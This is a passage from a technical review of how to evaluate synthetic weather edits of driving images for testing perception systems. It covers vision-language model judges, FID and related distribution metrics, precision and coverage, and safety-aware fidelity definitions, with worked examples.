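| Gemini | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.958 |
| OpenAI | 0.916 | 0.817 | 0.858 | 0.840 |
| Real photographs | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

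Fog was the easiest condition, and even the two rule-based libraries scored 0.617 and 0.642. For snow, albumentations scored 0.033. Flux scored 0.925 for snow but 0.176 for night, where it often made the scene almost black.

The judges behind these averages differed widely. Claude accepted 76% of the edits and GPT-4o 72%, but Gemini accepted only 44%. Gemini also accepted 99% of the real photographs, more than either of the others, so a general tendency to reject images does not explain its low rate for edits. With Gemini as the only judge, Qwen's rate falls to 0.850 and imgaug's to 0.013. The order of the four generative editors stays the same whichever judges are included, so the ranking is much more reliable than the rates.

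Kappa on the edits was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. On the real photographs it was 0.13 to 0.33, which Ruck and colleagues take as a sign that the judges had different thresholds. The imbalance described above explains much of the drop. The published rates imply that Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answer for about 88% of the edits and 91% of the real photographs, even though their kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.19.

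A model might also favour images from its own company, but Gemini's acceptance rates don't show this. It accepted 74% of Google's edits, while the other two judges accepted 98%. Ruck and colleagues see this as possible self-criticism, but the figures don't show that either, because Gemini was stricter with every editor and the gap was larger for OpenAI's edits (63% against 98%).

### Why the judges rejected edits

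Each rejection came with a written explanation. Three language models classified the reason in each of the 1,036 explanations as an artificial appearance, an altered scene, or both. The percentages below are shares of those classifications, and the small remainder was unclear.

| Editor | Acceptance rate | Rejections | Appearance only | Altered scene only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.948 | 25 | 28.0% | 66.7% | 1.3% |
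| Gemini | 0.902 | 47 | 58.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI | 0.858 | 68 | 17.6% | 74.0% | 2.9% |
| Flux | 0.626 | 179 | 77.7% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| imgaug | 0.263 | 353 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| albumentations | 0.242 | 364 | 82.1% | 0.7% | 16.6% |

Most rejected Albumentations images, like those from imgaug, looked artificial, while most rejected edits from Qwen and OpenAI had altered the scene. The clearest case is OpenAI's rain, which the judges rejected 22 times. Of the classifications, 94% were for an altered scene alone and none were for appearance alone. An altered scene is also harder to spot, since a convincing snowy street with one van missing looks fine until someone compares it with the original.

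These percentages are shares of rejections, but an engineer needs to know how often each model alters the scene across all edits. Qwen's 66.7% is a share of 25 rejections, which is about 17 of 480 judgements, or 3.5%. For OpenAI it is about 50 of 480, or 10%. The high share of scene changes among Qwen's rejections is therefore not a reason to avoid it.

Ruck and colleagues conclude that rule-based methods preserve the scene perfectly, which is nearly true of imgaug but not of albumentations. If the "both" column is included, albumentations received about 63 judgements that mention an altered scene, more than OpenAI's 52. Many of them concern snow edits, and one example was so overexposed that it had lost almost all colour and detail. An image in which a car has faded into white may be as useless to the test as one in which the car has been deleted.

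All of these counts depend on what the judges noticed and wrote down. A judge that has already rejected an image for its fake snow has little reason to look for a missing car. Ruck and colleagues acknowledge that using separate judges for the two criteria would have been cleaner.

### Comparing edits with real photographs

For snow, Qwen and Flux both scored 0.925, slightly above the 0.917 for real photographs, and Ruck and colleagues write that leading generative editors match or exceed real images for most conditions. But the difference for snow is one judgement, 111 acceptances out of 120 against 110. A bigger problem is that the judges saw each edit beside its original and checked two things, but saw each real photograph alone and only decided whether it showed realistic snow. The two acceptance rates therefore measure different things. The extra requirement probably lowered the edits'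 score, but seeing the clear street next to the snowy one may have raised it by making the added snow more obvious.

A fairer test would mix the edits with real photographs, show each image alone and ask the same question every time. A second round could show the originals and ask only about the content. ACDC's matching views would make a good control for that round because the traffic in them is different, so a judge that reports no change between two such views isn't checking the cars.

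It is also unclear why the judges rejected some real snow. Ruck and colleagues suggest that the weather in those photographs may have been mild, and that edited images may score well because they exaggerate the weather. However, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings in which the condition was intense, so mild weather is a weaker explanation, although single frames could still show little of it. If judges do prefer exaggerated weather, an engineer who keeps only accepted images will end up with images that show heavier snow than the target environment has, and probably with more false alarms.

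The study used no human judges and tested no driving system on the images. The authors all work for Advai, an AI assurance company with an interest in automated checks being trusted. The rates show what three models accepted, not whether a car detector would respond to Qwen's snow as it does to real snow.

Two other studies suggest that the answer could be no. Liang and colleagues report that generated driving scenes can look appealing and still reduce detection or segmentation accuracy by 30–50%. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on each of their two fogs and then on real fog, and found no significant difference on real test images (0.272 for the fog people preferred, 0.279 for the other). This second result is weaker than it looks, because for the detectors they gave both fog programs the same distance estimates, which removed one of the differences people had seen, and because it concerns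 training data, where realism matters less.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ruck and colleagues also measured realism without judges, by checking how close each edit's embedding was to those of real photographs. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and repeated the analysis with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. For each condition, they calculated the mean embedding μ of the real images and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an image with embedding x is:

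d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the embedding were a single number, this would be the number of standard deviations between the image and the mean.

An edit can be far from real snow for reasons that have nothing to do with snow, such as an unusual street. The relative distance therefore subtracts the distance to a background group, here the real images of all four conditions together:

d_rel = d_snow − d_all

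An unusual street is far from both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to recognise images unlike a network's training data. In one test with two similar collections of small photographs, it raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

Ren and colleagues subtract squared distances, while Ruck and colleagues take the square roots first, which makes the cancellation less complete. Suppose the snow in an edited image is 3 standard deviations from real snow but average for bad weather in general, and the street is 4 standard deviations from both groups' means. With squares, the result is (9 + 16) − 16 = 9, the same as for an ordinary street. With roots, it is 5 − 4 = 1, whereas an ordinary street would give 3, so the unusual street makes the snow seem more realistic.

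In CLIP's embeddings, held-out real photographs had distances between 0.2 and 3.2, depending on the condition. The generative editors averaged between 46.5 and 99.9, and the rule-based libraries averaged 201.5 and 299.6. Generative edits were therefore more realistic by both distance and the judges' acceptance rates. The best editor depends on the measure, because OpenAI had the lowest average distance but only the third-highest acceptance rate.

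The disagreement was greatest for night edits. Qwen's snow edits had an average distance of 6.3, but its night edits averaged 185, even though the judges accepted 96% of them. Some nearly black Flux images, which all three judges rejected, had distances of 92 to 142, while some Gemini and Qwen images that all three accepted had distances of 337 to 406. Ruck and colleagues looked at such cases themselves and concluded that the judges were more reliable. In their view, the embeddings respond mainly to overall darkness and do not capture whether the street lamps and headlights make sense.

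They may be right about the black images, but the rest may have another explanation. They instructed the editors to create an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects stay clearly visible, whereas ACDC's reference photographs were taken at night. If the editors followed this instruction, the edits really are unlike the reference images, and the distance reflects a difference that the judges accepted. A detector could then pass a test on bright dusk scenes and fail on a dark road. Camera position can't explain the gap, because ACDC's camera was in front of the windscreen both at night and in clear weather, and behind it in fog, rain and snow.

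The distance was plainly wrong for at least one rain image. An image edited with albumentations scored −2.4, closer to real rain than a typical rain photograph, because of its blue tint, even though it showed no raindrops or wet surfaces.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Ruck and colleagues cite a survey in which vision-language models' scores for general image edits correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.94, but they warn that this may not hold for weather. Evidence from driving images is sparse. In *OmniDrive* (2026), a model judged whether neighbouring camera views of a generated street fitted together, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with the median of three human raters. Because that test measured consistency between views, it provides little evidence about how well models judge the realism of snow.

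Agreement between model and human judges also depends on what they are judging. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on broad qualities, such as whether an image fits its prompt, but was too lenient about visual defects, including glitches at object boundaries. A badly edited car is likely to have such defects around it, so an image the model accepts may still need a closer look.

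A model and people may accept different images even when they accept the same share of them. *VETO* (2026) compares a model judge with 9,000 human ratings of edited images. For one combination of editor and image protection, the success rates based on the model's and people's judgments were within one percentage point of each other. For another editor, people accepted more edits than the model did. An engineer who plans to discard individual images should compare the model's decisions with people's image by image.

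Agreement among models also doesn't show that they are right. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), model judges and people compared how strongly pairs of images expressed certain values. Kappa was 0.55 between the models but only 0.12 to 0.30 between each model and the human majority. The human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the model majority did so in 5. The task has little to do with weather, but the result shows that models can share a tendency that people don't have. The kappa of 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o could partly reflect such a tendency.

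Ruck's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models still have biases. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges, including GPT-5.5, on 1,196 edited images, adding details that should not affect the verdict. A made-up claim that most people liked the edit raised the scores from every judge, and a small sticker on the image shifted scores more than changing the brightness of the whole image. When the judges compared two edits, swapping their order reversed up to 60.9% of the choices, while repeating the same question reversed at most 10.5%. An engineer who uses a model to compare two snow editors should therefore show every pair in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same.

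## Measuring the distance between real and synthetic image sets

Judging images one at a time can miss problems with the set as a whole. For example, a thousand convincing pictures of light snow make a poor test if the real streets get both light and heavy snow. Relative Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation because it scores single images. Other measures compare whole sets of embeddings and require no labels or matched pairs, only a collection of real images from the target environment.

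### The Fréchet inception distance

The most widely used of these measures is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It treats each set of images as a cloud of points and measures how far apart the centres of the two clouds are and how much their spreads differ. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and record the 2,048 numbers (features) in its second-to-last layer.
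2. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix.
3. Combine them in this formula, where μ_A and A are the mean and covariance of the real set, and μ_B and B those of the synthetic set:

FID = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^(1/2))

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and (AB)^(1/2) is the matrix that gives AB when multiplied by itself. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same means and covariances score 0.

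Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. In the real set, their means are (0, 0) and their variances are (1, 1). In the synthetic set, the means are (1, 0) and the variances are (4, 1). The squared distance between the means is 1. Because the covariance matrices are diagonal, the second term is a sum over the features. The first feature contributes 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, and the second contributes 1 + 1 − 2√(1 × 1) = 0. The FID is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

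A fault that affects few images barely changes the FID. Suppose an editor works perfectly on 98% of images but erases a car in the other 2%, which makes their labels wrong. Suppose also that each erasure shifts one feature, whose variance is 1, by 3 and leaves the other features unchanged. The mean of that feature moves by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, and its variance rises to 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 9 = 1.176. The FID is 0.06² + (√1.176 − 1)², or about 0.011. An editor that harmlessly shifted that feature by a tenth of a standard deviation in every image, perhaps with a faint tint, would score about the same.

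In practice, random variation would hide such a small difference. If all 2,048 features were independent with a variance of 1, chance differences in the means alone would put two sets of 10,000 real photographs about 0.4 apart.

FID also ignores everything about the two clouds except their means and covariances, which describe a cloud completely only if it follows a normal distribution. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three firmly rejected a normal distribution. In a two-dimensional example, the paper split one cloud into four clusters and moved them further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the Fréchet distance between the two clouds stayed at zero.

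In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their Inception means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The results still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. This proves that a low FID does not guarantee realistic images. The comparison favors the noise somewhat, because Chen fitted it directly to the reference statistics, while the photographs' statistics had the random errors of a small sample. A weather editor would also not produce such images by accident.

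### Precision, recall, density and coverage

FID combines two faults, unrealistic images and missing variety, in one number. Precision and recall measure them separately. For precision, each real image's embedding is the centre of a sphere that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic images whose embeddings lie inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images whose embeddings lie inside at least one sphere built the same way around the synthetic images, with each sphere reaching to the k-th nearest synthetic neighbour.

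A single image far from all the others can distort both scores, because its sphere is very large. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed density and coverage, which use only the spheres around real images. In the formulas, xᵢ is a real image, yⱼ is a synthetic one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

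| Metric | Formula | Failure it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | (1/M) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ is in at least one real sphere] | Synthetic images unlike any real ones |
| Recall | (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ is in at least one synthetic sphere] | Kinds of real image that the synthetic set lacks |
| Density | (1/kM) Σⱼ (number of real spheres containing yⱼ) | Unrealistic images that pass only because they are near a real outlier |
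| Coverage | (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the sphere around xᵢ contains a synthetic image] | Missing variety that a few wild synthetic images would conceal from recall |

Suppose, for example, that the embedding is a single number, the real images are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and k is 2. The image at 10 shows a rare blizzard, and its sphere runs from 3 to 17. A generator that exaggerates the weather produces images at 8, 9, 11 and 12. All four are inside the blizzard's sphere, so precision is 1. Density is 0.5, because each synthetic image is in only one sphere. Recall and coverage are both 0.2, because the synthetic images resemble only one of the five real ones.

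Adding one absurd synthetic image at −20 raises recall from 0.2 to 1 but leaves coverage at 0.2. The image's second-nearest synthetic neighbour is at 9, so its sphere runs from −49 to 9 and contains all the ordinary real images.

The same effect occurred with real generators, though it was smaller. When Naeem and colleagues added the strangest outputs of a face generator to its ordinary ones, recall rose by more than 11%, and coverage by less than 2%. Recall was also less sensitive to lost variety. In a set of handwritten digits with a growing share of zeros, recall did not fall until more than 90% of the digits were zeros, whereas coverage fell gradually. An engineer relying on recall might therefore not notice that a generator produces light snow in nine images out of ten until even more variety is lost.

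Density and coverage also have known values for a perfect generator. When real and synthetic images come from the same distribution, density averages 1, and coverage averages:

1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)]

If the real and synthetic images come from the same distribution, the expected coverage for large sets of equal size is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.97 with k = 5. It is much lower when the synthetic set is small. With one editor's 40 snow edits and ACDC's 1,000 or so real snow photographs, it would be 0.18 for k = 5 even if the edits were perfect. No such formula exists for precision and recall, and in one test with two identical 64-dimensional distributions, they were only 0.68 and 0.67.

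### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct score for a set of snow edits, so it is hard to tell whether a metric works. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, avoided this problem by using artificial distributions for which they could work out how a good metric should behave. They ran 15 such checks on six fidelity metrics, including precision and density, and six diversity metrics, including recall and coverage. A program applied the pass marks. Fidelity here means general resemblance to real data.

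All 12 metrics passed the easiest check, giving lower scores as the centres of two normal distributions moved apart, but each failed many of the other checks. For example, none could reliably distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, which would matter for a table in which ages should be whole years. Most of these failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine.

The most important check for test data is whether a metric detects one wrong dimension among many correct ones. The real data follow a standard normal distribution in every dimension. The synthetic data follow the same distribution, except that the mean of the first dimension is 6 instead of 0. The first dimension alone is enough to separate the two sets almost perfectly, so a good metric should give a score near 0, however many correct dimensions there are. Räisä and colleagues increased the number of correct dimensions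 from 1 to 1,000, with 1,000 data points in each set.

Every metric failed, because its score changed as the correct dimensions were added. Integrated α-precision and β-recall stayed near 0 at both ends of the range but varied too much in between. Both produce the embedding with a network trained on the real data, and the researchers suspect this network learned to emphasize the faulty dimension.

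The other metrics use straight-line distance, which fails to reveal a fault in one dimension when many others are correct. With one faulty dimension and one correct one, the average squared distance is 4 between two real points and 40 between a real and a synthetic point. With one faulty dimension and 1,000 correct ones, these averages are 2,002 and 2,038. The difference is still 36, but the squared distance between two real points now has a standard deviation of about 89, so the fault is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

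Violations of domain rules are often faults of this kind. A car drawn at twice its proper height is one wrong relationship in an image with thousands of correct details. Impossible dates in hospital records can be even harder to detect, because each column may have the right distribution on its own. An engineer who cares about such a rule should test it directly, since a good score on these metrics is almost no evidence that the data follow it.

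Räisä and colleagues also advise against using any of the metrics to make absolute judgments, such as whether a generator is good enough. The scores have no stable scale. In some checks with 64 dimensions, an integrated α-precision of about 0.5 was the best possible score, while with fewer dimensions the same score indicated poor data. Density should be about 1 for perfect data, but it rose to about 200 in some checks where the two distributions differed.

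Real images are nothing like these toy distributions, but the researchers argue that simple distributions isolate one fault at a time and have known answers, and that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is convincing as a warning, since real data can contain several of these faults at once. It is less useful for predicting how badly a metric will do on a particular set of images. A missing car may change hundreds of Inception features instead of one, which would make it easier to detect than the toy check suggests, or it may change hardly any. The researchers accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, provided its users know which faults it misses.

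### How many images are enough

Computing FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 4 million entries, which takes many images. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 for a reliable value. With fewer, the score is too high even for perfect data. Chen compared sets of real photographs from the same collection, for which the true distance is zero, and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 2.0 with 25,000. An engineer who scored one editor on 2,000 images and another on 25,000 could easily pick the worse one.

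*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no estimator of FID can be right on average for all distributions, so no correction removes this error in every case. The paper introduces an alternative, the kernel inception distance (KID), which does have such an estimator.

The problem is worst where synthetic data are most needed. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 2,048 images or fewer, the covariance matrix lacks full rank, because so few points cannot vary in every direction. ACDC has only about 1,000 photographs per condition, and Foggy Driving has only 101.

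Other metrics also depend on the number of images. Räisä and colleagues found this dependence in all 12 metrics they studied, and in many of them even at around 10,000 data points. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found the density metric unreliable as the number of samples grew.

### How the embedding and the reference images change the score

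Jayasumana and colleagues also object to the Inception features. The network learned from about a million photographs, each with one prominent object, so it may represent complicated scenes poorly. They compared the image generator Muse with a version of it that stopped refining its images early. Human raters compared the two versions' images for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases. But the early-stopped version had the better FID, at 18.42 against 21.40, and also the better KID. FID also improved, from 21.40 to 18.02, when the researchers replaced a fifth of the codes that a decoder turns into each image, even though this made the images visibly worse.

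Their alternative, CMMD, replaces Inception with CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two real images, y and y′ are two synthetic ones, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k gives the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they get further apart. If the sets match, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is 0. CMMD multiplies it by 1,000 for readability. KID uses the same formula with Inception features and a different k. The CMMD values, 0.721 for the full version and 0.951 for the early-stopped one, matched the raters' judgments. CMMD also gave consistent values with far fewer images than FID needed.

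However, CMMD is no better at revealing rare faults. If a share p of the images is defective and the rest are perfect, MMD² equals p² times the value for the defective images alone. With 2% of images defective, CMMD would be only about 0.0004, even if those images were as far from real photographs as those of the early-stopped Muse.

Another possible reason the raters disagreed with FID is that they judged single images, while FID compares sets and penalises missing variety. A generator can therefore improve each picture and still get a worse FID by making the pictures more alike. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found evidence for this. They varied the number of refinement steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared its images with six reference collections, five of real photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. More steps generally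 improved the images, according to an automated quality score. FID also improved when the reference collection consisted of faces, but it got worse with varied collections of photographs such as COCO. On the varied collections, FID followed recall more closely than precision.

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly the reference images cluster in the embedding. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six collections, two of them of faces. But the dependence on the reference collection also appeared with KID and with features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, so a better embedding does not remove it. An editor could therefore score better against photographs from one snowy town than against photographs from a whole country.

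Changing the embedding can reverse a ranking. *BRICS* (2023) reports a comparison in which the generator Projected GAN had the best FID of all the methods with Inception features, but the worst score with CLIP features. *M3-Score* (2026) notes that networks trained on everyday photographs may also be a poor choice for other kinds of data, including medical images. Naeem and colleagues got more plausible results from a network with random, untrained weights when they evaluated generated recordings of spoken digits, shown as pictures of their sound frequencies. Coverage was 0.65 with the untrained network but only 0.02 with one trained on photographs, even though the recordings included a variety of digits. They judged plausibility by listening to the recordings, so this is weak evidence for untrained networks in general.

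The embedding should also be independent of the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports distances in both DINOv2 and CLIP features, and treats CLIP as the more independent choice for one generator that was built on DINOv2 features. That generator is the only one for which the best method differs between the two distances.

### Newer distances

MIND, a 2026 metric from Google DeepMind, addresses some of FID's weaknesses. It projects the embeddings onto a random direction, so that each image becomes a single number. It then sorts the real and synthetic numbers, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences, repeating this for many directions. Because MIND compares the full distribution along each direction, a synthetic set needs more than the same means and covariances as the real set to get a perfect score. Berthet and colleagues altered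 images to make their means and covariances match those of real photographs, which cut FID to 11% of its original value and MIND to 31%. MIND could distinguish generated images from real ones with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

They also mixed celebrity portraits into a set of everyday photographs, in proportions from 1% to 10%, and checked whether each metric put the mixtures in the right order. With at least 5,000 images, MIND ordered them better than FID and about as well as MMD. However, a portrait among photographs of animals and vehicles is a much bigger anomaly than a missing car.

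Chen's ZID combines six statistics and adds a significance test. The test shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times and counts how often the shuffled sets score at least as high as the original sets. Chen altered the Inception features of real images in several ways and measured how often each metric detected the change. The table gives results for 200 images in each set, with thresholds set for a false detection rate of about 5%.

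| Change to the features | FID | KID | Density | Recall | Coverage | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation shrunk by 5% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Random noise added | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| All images shifted in one direction | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Two of ten classes missing | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FID and density have almost opposite strengths here, so using both would catch more changes than either alone. ZID detected all four changes fairly often, but its designer chose the changes and their sizes. A significant result shows only that two sets differ, not whether the difference matters to a car detector. With enough images, nearly any synthetic set would differ significantly from the real one.

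### Comparing generators under one fixed protocol

These distances are still useful for choosing between generators, or for noticing when a new version of a generator is worse. The engineer has to keep everything except the generator the same, including the real photographs, the number of images, the embedding and the preprocessing. Even the method of resizing images can change FID considerably. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, for example, compared three types of generator using equal numbers of real and synthetic images.

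The engineer could split ACDC's real snow photographs by route into two halves, so that near-identical frames don't end up in both. The first half is the reference. Each editor then adds snow to the clear-day views that match the second half, so that its output shows the same places as those photographs. The engineer measures the distance from the reference to each editor's images and to the real photographs in the second half. The distance to the real photographs is the score that real snow gets with this number of images. With about 500 images in each set, KID or CMMD would be a better choice than FID.

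Repeating the comparison with different divisions of the routes shows how much the scores vary by chance. If one editor wins nearly every time, including with a second embedding, the engineer has a good reason to prefer it. If the winner changes, the engineer who followed Räisä's advice to compute several suitable metrics has at least avoided choosing an editor based on one lucky score. A fault that both editors share, such as leaving the road surface bare, may hardly affect the ranking, so the engineer still has to look for it separately.

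## Comparing a system's responses to matched real and synthetic images

FID and its alternatives compare images without running the system under test, so they do not show which differences affect its output. A steering network's output may barely change when a van is missing from the opposite lane, but change a lot when the road texture is slightly different. With matched pairs, an engineer can run the system on both images and compare the results. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) does this with detectors trained on real driving images, because image-quality scores do not show how an image will affect a perception model's output.

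### Five levels of fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, defined four levels of fidelity for a single synthetic image. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap*, added a fifth, which concerns the parts of the image that determine the system's output. (Their paper appeared at a 2026 IEEE conference under the title *Quantifying Fidelity*.)

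All five start from a description of a scene, such as "two cars ahead, rain". In the table, x_s is a synthetic image made from the description, x is a real image that fits it, and f is the system under test. The synthetic image has fidelity at a given level if at least one real image x meets that level's condition. The engineer chooses the distance D and tolerance ε for each level.

| Level | Condition | What the engineer compares |
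|---|---|---|
| Input | D(x_s, x) ≤ ε | Pixels or general appearance |
| Latent-feature | D(f_l(x_s), f_l(x)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l | Activations inside the network |
| Output | D(f(x_s), f(x)) ≤ ε | Steering angles, boxes or masks |
| Safety-aware | S(f(x_s)) = S(f(x)) | Only the part S of the output that affects safety |
| Decisive-feature | D(M(x_s), M(x)) ≤ ε | Maps M of the regions that determine the output |

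Only input fidelity is independent of the system, so the engineer has to measure the other four again for each new system and after retraining an existing one.

Safaei and colleagues accept a synthetic image for testing if one real image meets all three of the input, output and decisive-feature conditions. They leave out latent features because many activations in a network's inner layers have no influence on its output.

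### When similar images guarantee similar outputs

Input fidelity guarantees output fidelity only if the system is robust enough around the synthetic image. Let r be the robustness radius, meaning that every image within distance r of x_s gives an output within ε_out of f(x_s). The proof by Cheng and colleagues takes two lines:

1. Input fidelity means that some real image x satisfies D(x_s, x) ≤ ε_in.
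2. If ε_in ≤ r, then x is within the robustness radius, so D(f(x_s), f(x)) ≤ ε_out.

If ε_in is larger than r, the second line does not hold, and the outputs may be completely different. The radius r can be very small. Cheng and colleagues point to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

Generators are much less accurate than that. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, a November 2026 study by Safaei's group, tested ten generators trained to reproduce particular rendered frames. Even the most accurate one was off by an average of 9% of the brightness range per pixel. A photorealistic copy of a street will therefore usually fall outside the radius. The system's output on the copy may still match its output on the original, but the engineer has to run the system to find out.

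### A near car and a far car

Cheng and colleagues illustrate safety-aware fidelity with automatic emergency braking. Two cars are ahead in the rain, one near and one far. The detector outputs a 1 for each car it finds and a 0 for each car it misses, with the near car first. Only the near car matters for braking, so S keeps only the first number.

| Output on real image | Output on synthetic image | Output fidelity | Safety-aware fidelity |
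|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | No | Yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | No | No (missed failure) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No | No (false alarm) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes | Yes (both show the failure) |

In the first row, the generator may have drawn the distant car badly, but the braking decision would be correct either way. In the last row, the detector makes the same dangerous mistake on both images, which is what a good test image should reveal.

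Evaluators have to decide which cars count as near, and that depends on speed. With one second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 118 metres from 130 km/h. A stationary car 100 metres ahead is therefore critical on a motorway, even though it would be irrelevant in town.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues ignored objects whose bounding boxes were smaller than a set area, which they admit is an oversimplification. The back of a lorry 60 metres away takes up more of the picture than a small child 15 metres away, so a rule based on area could keep the lorry and drop the child.

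### What the definitions leave out

All five definitions are weak because they require only that some matching real image exists. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 1 of every 1,000 real photographs that fit the description "car ahead, heavy snow". A bad generator smears every car beyond recognition, so the detector misses all of them. Each of these images still has output and safety-aware fidelity, because at least one matching real photograph leads to the same error. The synthetic test gives a failure rate of 100%, while the true rate is 0.1%.

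A generator that produces only light flurries also passes. The detector finds the car in every synthetic image, and each success has a real counterpart, so the test never reveals the failure. Cheng and colleagues want the absence of safety problems on synthetic images to provide a strong guarantee for real ones, but their definitions do not provide that guarantee. They describe the definitions as one-sided, since each response to a synthetic image needs a counterpart among the responses to real images, but not the reverse. Adding the reverse condition would catch both of these generators, but not one whose images lead to the right kinds of response in the wrong proportions.

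The score also depends on the wording of the description. More real images fit "a road in winter" than "a red van 20 metres ahead in heavy snow", so a vague description makes every generator look better. Collecting more photographs also makes generators look better. The nearest photograph in a small collection may be much further from the synthetic image than the nearest one that could exist, so the measured distance starts too large and shrinks as the collection grows.

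Matched pairs avoid most of this because the engineer chooses the real image in advance. Both groups use matched pairs in their experiments, so the experiments are stricter than the definitions.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) propose a separate condition for the frequency of errors. The estimated failure rates on real and synthetic data must agree within a tolerance, with a stated level of confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate about an 83% probability that the gap is within two percentage points, below the 95% they require. They also note that similar rates can come from very different failures, so this condition does not replace comparing matched pairs.

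### Ninety photographs and three detectors

Cheng and colleagues removed repetitive images from KITTI, picked 90 of the remaining photographs at random and made four synthetic versions of each. For the first, they restyled the photograph to look like an image from the CARLA simulator. For the second and third, they extracted the photograph's edges and its depth map, and generated a new image from each using a diffusion model with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the model follow the edges or depth map it is given. For the fourth, they used ChatGPT to describe the photograph and DALL-E 3 to generate an image from the description.

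They ran three ready-made detectors on the first three sets and counted inconsistent detections, meaning large objects that a detector found in one image of a pair but missed in the other. In one photograph with six nearby cars, a detector missed two. In the synthetic version, it found those two but missed another that it had found in the photograph. The synthetic version therefore failed to reproduce two real failures and produced one false alarm. If the detector found the other three cars in both images, its total rose only from four cars to five, although its result changed for half of them.

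The table gives the number of inconsistent detections across the 90 pairs. Each range runs from the best to the worst result among the 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness that the researchers tried.

| Detector | Restyled as CARLA | Redrawn from edges | Redrawn from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

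The CARLA-style images did best with two of the detectors, and about as well as the edge-based ones with SSD300. This ranking may partly reflect how much of the photograph each method keeps, since restyling starts from the full photograph while the other two methods keep only its edges or depths. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would get the best possible score, zero, but would be useless for testing.

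The counts also combine missed failures with false alarms, which an engineer would want to see separately. They can't be converted into error rates without the number of large objects in the photographs.

The researchers considered small objects too distant to matter. At the best settings for the CARLA-style images, excluding these objects reduced Faster R-CNN's inconsistencies by more than half, from 462 to 215. FCOS's inconsistencies fell only from 112 to 105.

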